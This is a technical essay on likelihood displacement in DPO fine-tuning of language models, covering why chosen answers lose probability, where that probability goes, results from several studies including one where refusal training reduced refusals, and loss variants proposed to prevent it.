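The size of the drop in a chosen answer's probability is a poor guide to the damage. The largest drop in the table is harmless because Llama's probability mostly moved from "Yes" to "yes", while the smallest drop is more worrying because some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

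Similar words cause trouble because of how a language model scores words. Each word's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's internal vector for the text so far. If training changes only the internal vector, each DPO update moves it in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words' vectors have in common, which for "No" and "Never" includes much of the negation.

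Suppose that for every point the gap widens, the score of "Never" falls by one point, "No" stays the same and "Yes" rises by half a point. With made-up starting probabilities, repeated training on this one pair gives the following results.

| Gap | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 87.7% | 3.8% | 8.5% | 0.64 |
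| 2 | 85.0% | 1.4% | 13.6% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 69.6% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 23.7% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 0.37 |

At first "No" gains probability because "Never" still has some to lose. Once "Never" has almost none left, "Yes" can grow only by taking probability from "No". The loss keeps falling in both phases. A developer who stopped early would see a modest improvement, but repeating the pair further would produce a model that usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

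*3D-Properties* (2024) reports the same pattern in small-scale experiments, where the chosen answers gained probability early in training, then lost it to answers outside the data. The paper acknowledges that real DPO runs usually last one epoch and use each pair only a few times. It argues that the comparison still holds if each answer in the experiments is treated as a token, since tokens recur many times even in a single epoch.

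For longer answers, the gradient gives a more general condition. Write *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η on a pair with margin *m*, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by about

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of raising the chosen answer's probability directly, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger, the second term outweighs the first and the chosen answer becomes less likely.

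Preference datasets contain many pairs of this kind. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the chosen answer is that Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler, and the rejected answer says the same without calling him the protagonist. For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, Yang and colleagues found that the product *g*<sub>w</sub> · *g*<sub>l</sub> was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. Lowering the rejected answer's probability therefore tends to lower the chosen answer's too, but a DPO update lowers the chosen answer's probability overall only when the product exceeds ‖*g*<sub>w</sub>‖².

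Razin and colleagues turned the condition into a score that needs no gradients. They add up the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each answer, giving *H*<sub>w</sub> and *H*<sub>l</sub>, and calculate

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

In a test of the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score, models were trained on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The likelihood of the preferred answers fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in subsets with low scores. Simpler measures, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict these changes.

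Answer length also affects the score. If every token had the same internal vector, with norm 1, a 100-token chosen answer and a 150-token rejected answer would score 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be −7,500. Real vectors differ, but most of their dot products are positive, so the chosen answer's probability is more likely to fall when the rejected answer is longer.

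### When training to refuse reduces refusals

The most striking harm occurred in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better than non-refusals. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the winner.

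After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It dropped similarly on the test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the dispreferred answer were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

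The drop in refusals cannot be a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because the training aimed only at refusal. Pairs of two refusals were not the only cause, since training only on pairs in which both answers complied also reduced refusals.

Razin and colleagues did not compare repeated pairs with new ones, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of repetition. It does suggest that adding more pairs of the same kind would not have helped. Their theory predicts that, under some conditions, additional pairs make a chosen answer's probability fall further, and other researchers had already found in experiments that larger datasets can worsen displacement.

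### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, propose an explanation they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely, much of the probability moves to the answer that was already most likely, and most other answers become less likely.

Suppose a model is choosing one token from four candidates with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 lowers its score by 0.99 and raises the score of each other token by that token's probability, so the most likely token's score rises by 0.70 and the second most likely token's by only 0.20. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second most likely token has lost almost a third of its probability, although training did not target it and the rejected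 token's probability started at only 0.01.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. In this simple example, that upward push cancels the squeeze if the chosen and rejected tokens compete for the same position. But after the two answers diverge, DPO pushes rejected tokens down at positions with no chosen token to push up. Because the network uses the same weights for all text, the squeeze can spread to similar text, including the chosen answer.

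Later experiments found the same pattern over several epochs. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tested three small coding models every 100 updates. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and variants of both became less likely, while the models' top choice became more likely. Running SFT first did not prevent this.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the shift on the dialogue data that Park and colleagues had used. They trained Pythia-410M for five or six epochs on 5,000 pairs in batches of 4, or about 1,250 updates per epoch. On held-out pairs, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9, that of the rejected answers by 26.4, and that of unrelated answers by 27.6, while that of the model's top choice rose by 5.9. Preference accuracy would not reveal these changes, because the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened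 by 14.5.

The lost probability can also go to sequences that training never used. Rafailov and colleagues found this in a toy experiment with a small recurrent network and only 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of the sequences, and took the single preference pair from those three. The sequences in the pair generally lost probability, and a few unseen sequences gained most of it.

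This happened at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, but the DPO results were noisy. In one run at β = 0.1, the chosen sequence kept a substantial share of its probability, and further runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently. A single preference pair allows so many solutions that the one training reaches partly depends on chance.

### A fall that can accompany improvement

Rafailov and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers need not be harmful. In their 2024 summarization experiments, they compared win rates with the average log-ratio of the chosen answers on held-out prompts. As the chosen answers became less likely, the win rate rose at first and started to drop only after their likelihood had fallen past a certain point.

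They argue that the average log-probability of the chosen answers must fall somewhat when the reference model has already learned to imitate them. Suppose the reference model gives two good summaries a probability of 0.5 each, and both appear equally often as chosen answers. If training moves these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-ratio of new to old probability is (log 1.6 + log 0.4)/2, or about −0.22. Moving them to 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same result. Any departure from the reference model lowers the average, even if readers prefer the summary that became more likely.

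More formally, if the chosen answers are distributed like the reference model's own answers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side starts at zero and cannot be positive. *From r to Q* (2024) makes the same argument and reports that, without SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of the chosen answers stayed above zero with little trend. But SFT cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues also produced displacement in models trained without it.

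By this argument, a fall in the probability of the preferred answers is normal, but it isn't always safe. The average measures distance from the reference model, not which answers replaced the old ones. For a summarizer, the replacements may be other decent summaries. In the refusal experiment, they included compliance with unsafe requests.

### When a model starts counting

In extreme cases, a collapse is obvious from the output. Zhang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to favour answers that express individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity. At β = 0.05, the model ended its answers by counting up from 1 or repeating itself over and over.

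Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem, and the model still learned. On the best of the study's datasets, the new model expressed these values more strongly than the original in 87% of comparisons. The study also used β = 0.05 for its other DPO runs, including those with a smaller Llama model, so the low value alone does not explain the collapse. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times Zephyr's, which made training easier to destabilize.

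A model might start counting or looping if probability has concentrated on the most predictable continuation. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* also discusses models that keep repeating similar simple phrases after fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues don't connect the collapse to the chosen answers' probabilities or to a particular number of epochs, so it is weak evidence about either displacement or the effect of repeated data.

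### Protecting the chosen answer

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answers, so that training minimizes the DPO loss minus λ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*), where λ is the weight on the SFT loss. DPO gives a pair's gradient less weight as the margin grows, but the weight on the SFT gradient stays constant. In the refusal experiment, the SFT loss prevented the drop in refusals. However, training for several epochs then includes several epochs of SFT on the same answers, which can also cause overfitting.

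DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the loss only when the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. It then subtracts λ times the size of that fall from the gap. In the opening example, the gap is 40 and the chosen answer has fallen by 20. With λ = 5, the adjusted gap is 40 − 100 = −60, the margin is −6, and the loss is 6.0 instead of 0.018. Letting both answers fall therefore no longer produces a low loss on this pair.

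In the refusal experiment, filtering the data raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT loss did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-adjusted version of CHES. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but displacement returned when they kept more. A filter this strict leaves so few pairs that a developer may want to repeat them, and the experiment does not show how many passes would be safe.

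DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number below 1, which weakens the push against that answer. Yang and colleagues prove that this raises the chosen answer's probability relative to ordinary DPO when the gradients for the two answers point in similar directions, though it usually also shrinks the margin between the answers. In their tests with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, it largely removed the fall in the chosen answer's probability, and the resulting models won more comparisons than those trained with DPO.

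Mouiche and Bahi got a much less encouraging result for DPO-Shift with their smaller model. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the downward push on rejected answers only when those answers are already very unlikely. One version sharply reduces a rejected answer's log-ratio once the typical probability of its tokens drops below about 0.1. The table shows changes in log-probability on the dialogue data after five or six epochs.

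| Training | Gap between the answers | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Extended SFT before DPO did not reduce the fall in the preferred answers' likelihood, so a better starting point does not replace protection during training. IPO and Cal-DPO, which both have a finite target, removed most or all of this fall. However, IPO does not always prevent it, as Razin and colleagues also saw preferred answers become less likely with IPO in their one-word experiments.

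The conflicting results for DPO-Shift may come from the different models and datasets, or from the way its multiplier changes during training. In one version, the multiplier starts below 1 and rises to 1, which turns the method back into ordinary DPO. On a long run, that would remove the protection when the model has drifted furthest.

Every method in the table trained on the same pairs for several epochs, yet the chosen answers became about 150,000 times less likely with DPO and about three times as likely with Gate-DPO. Repeating pairs is therefore not enough to make the chosen answers less likely, because the result depends on how the loss uses them.

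### Does repetition deepen the fall or prolong it?

Pipano and colleagues provide the most detailed record over several epochs. They trained adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 92,900 pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs, with β = 0.01 and about 1,450 updates per epoch. At the end of each epoch, they measured the probability of every chosen answer in the training set.

They compared DPO with SquaredPO, their own variant, which divides β by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its reference probability. If a chosen answer's probability falls to half its reference value, its effective β doubles, which counteracts a further fall. The "still falling" columns show how many of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch have fallen in every epoch since. Win rates are against the starting model.

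| Epoch | DPO: still falling | DPO: win rate | SquaredPO: still falling | SquaredPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 51.8% | – | 50.8% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 45.0% | 10.91% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 99.63% | 34.7% | 4.21% | 51.0% |

With DPO, almost every chosen answer whose probability started to fall kept becoming less likely, while the model went from about as good as its starting point to clearly worse. The low β helps explain why the probabilities kept falling, because it makes a pair's weight shrink slowly as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens. SquaredPO avoided this damage but barely improved the model, with win rates of about 51%.

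A second run shows that the fall can reverse. When Pipano and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, 93.7% of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first epoch did so again in the second, but only 40.0% did so in all three. More than half of the answers that fell in both of the first two epochs therefore stopped falling in the third, even though training repeated the same pairs. They may have remained well below their starting probabilities.

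In the Llama run, the win rate seems to have fallen faster relative to the learning rate as training went on. If the learning rate fell linearly to zero, the second epoch accounted for about 31% of the run's summed learning rate, and the last two epochs together for 25%. Yet the win rate dropped 6.8 points in the second epoch and 10.3 points in the last two. This pattern would fit growing harm from repetition, but it would also fit the hump-shaped curve from the summarization study, which gets steeper after its peak whether or not pairs repeat.

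The evidence fits better with repetition prolonging the fall in likelihood than with a special effect of seeing a pair again. Yang and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues, and Mouiche and Bahi all found that chosen answers became less likely even in held-out pairs, which the model had never trained on. An old pair also has less weight than a new one if its margin is larger, so repeating a pair should usually change the model less than training on a new one. However, the one-word experiments show that repeating a single pair can be enough to cause a severe fall, and a repeated pair may reduce the likelihood of its own answers more than other pairs would.

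The proposed experiment trains on half a dataset for one pass, then either repeats that half or trains on the other half. Comparing the log-probabilities of the first half's chosen answers in the two resulting models could help answer this question. If seeing a pair again lowers the probability of its chosen answer further, those answers should end up less likely in the model that repeated them.
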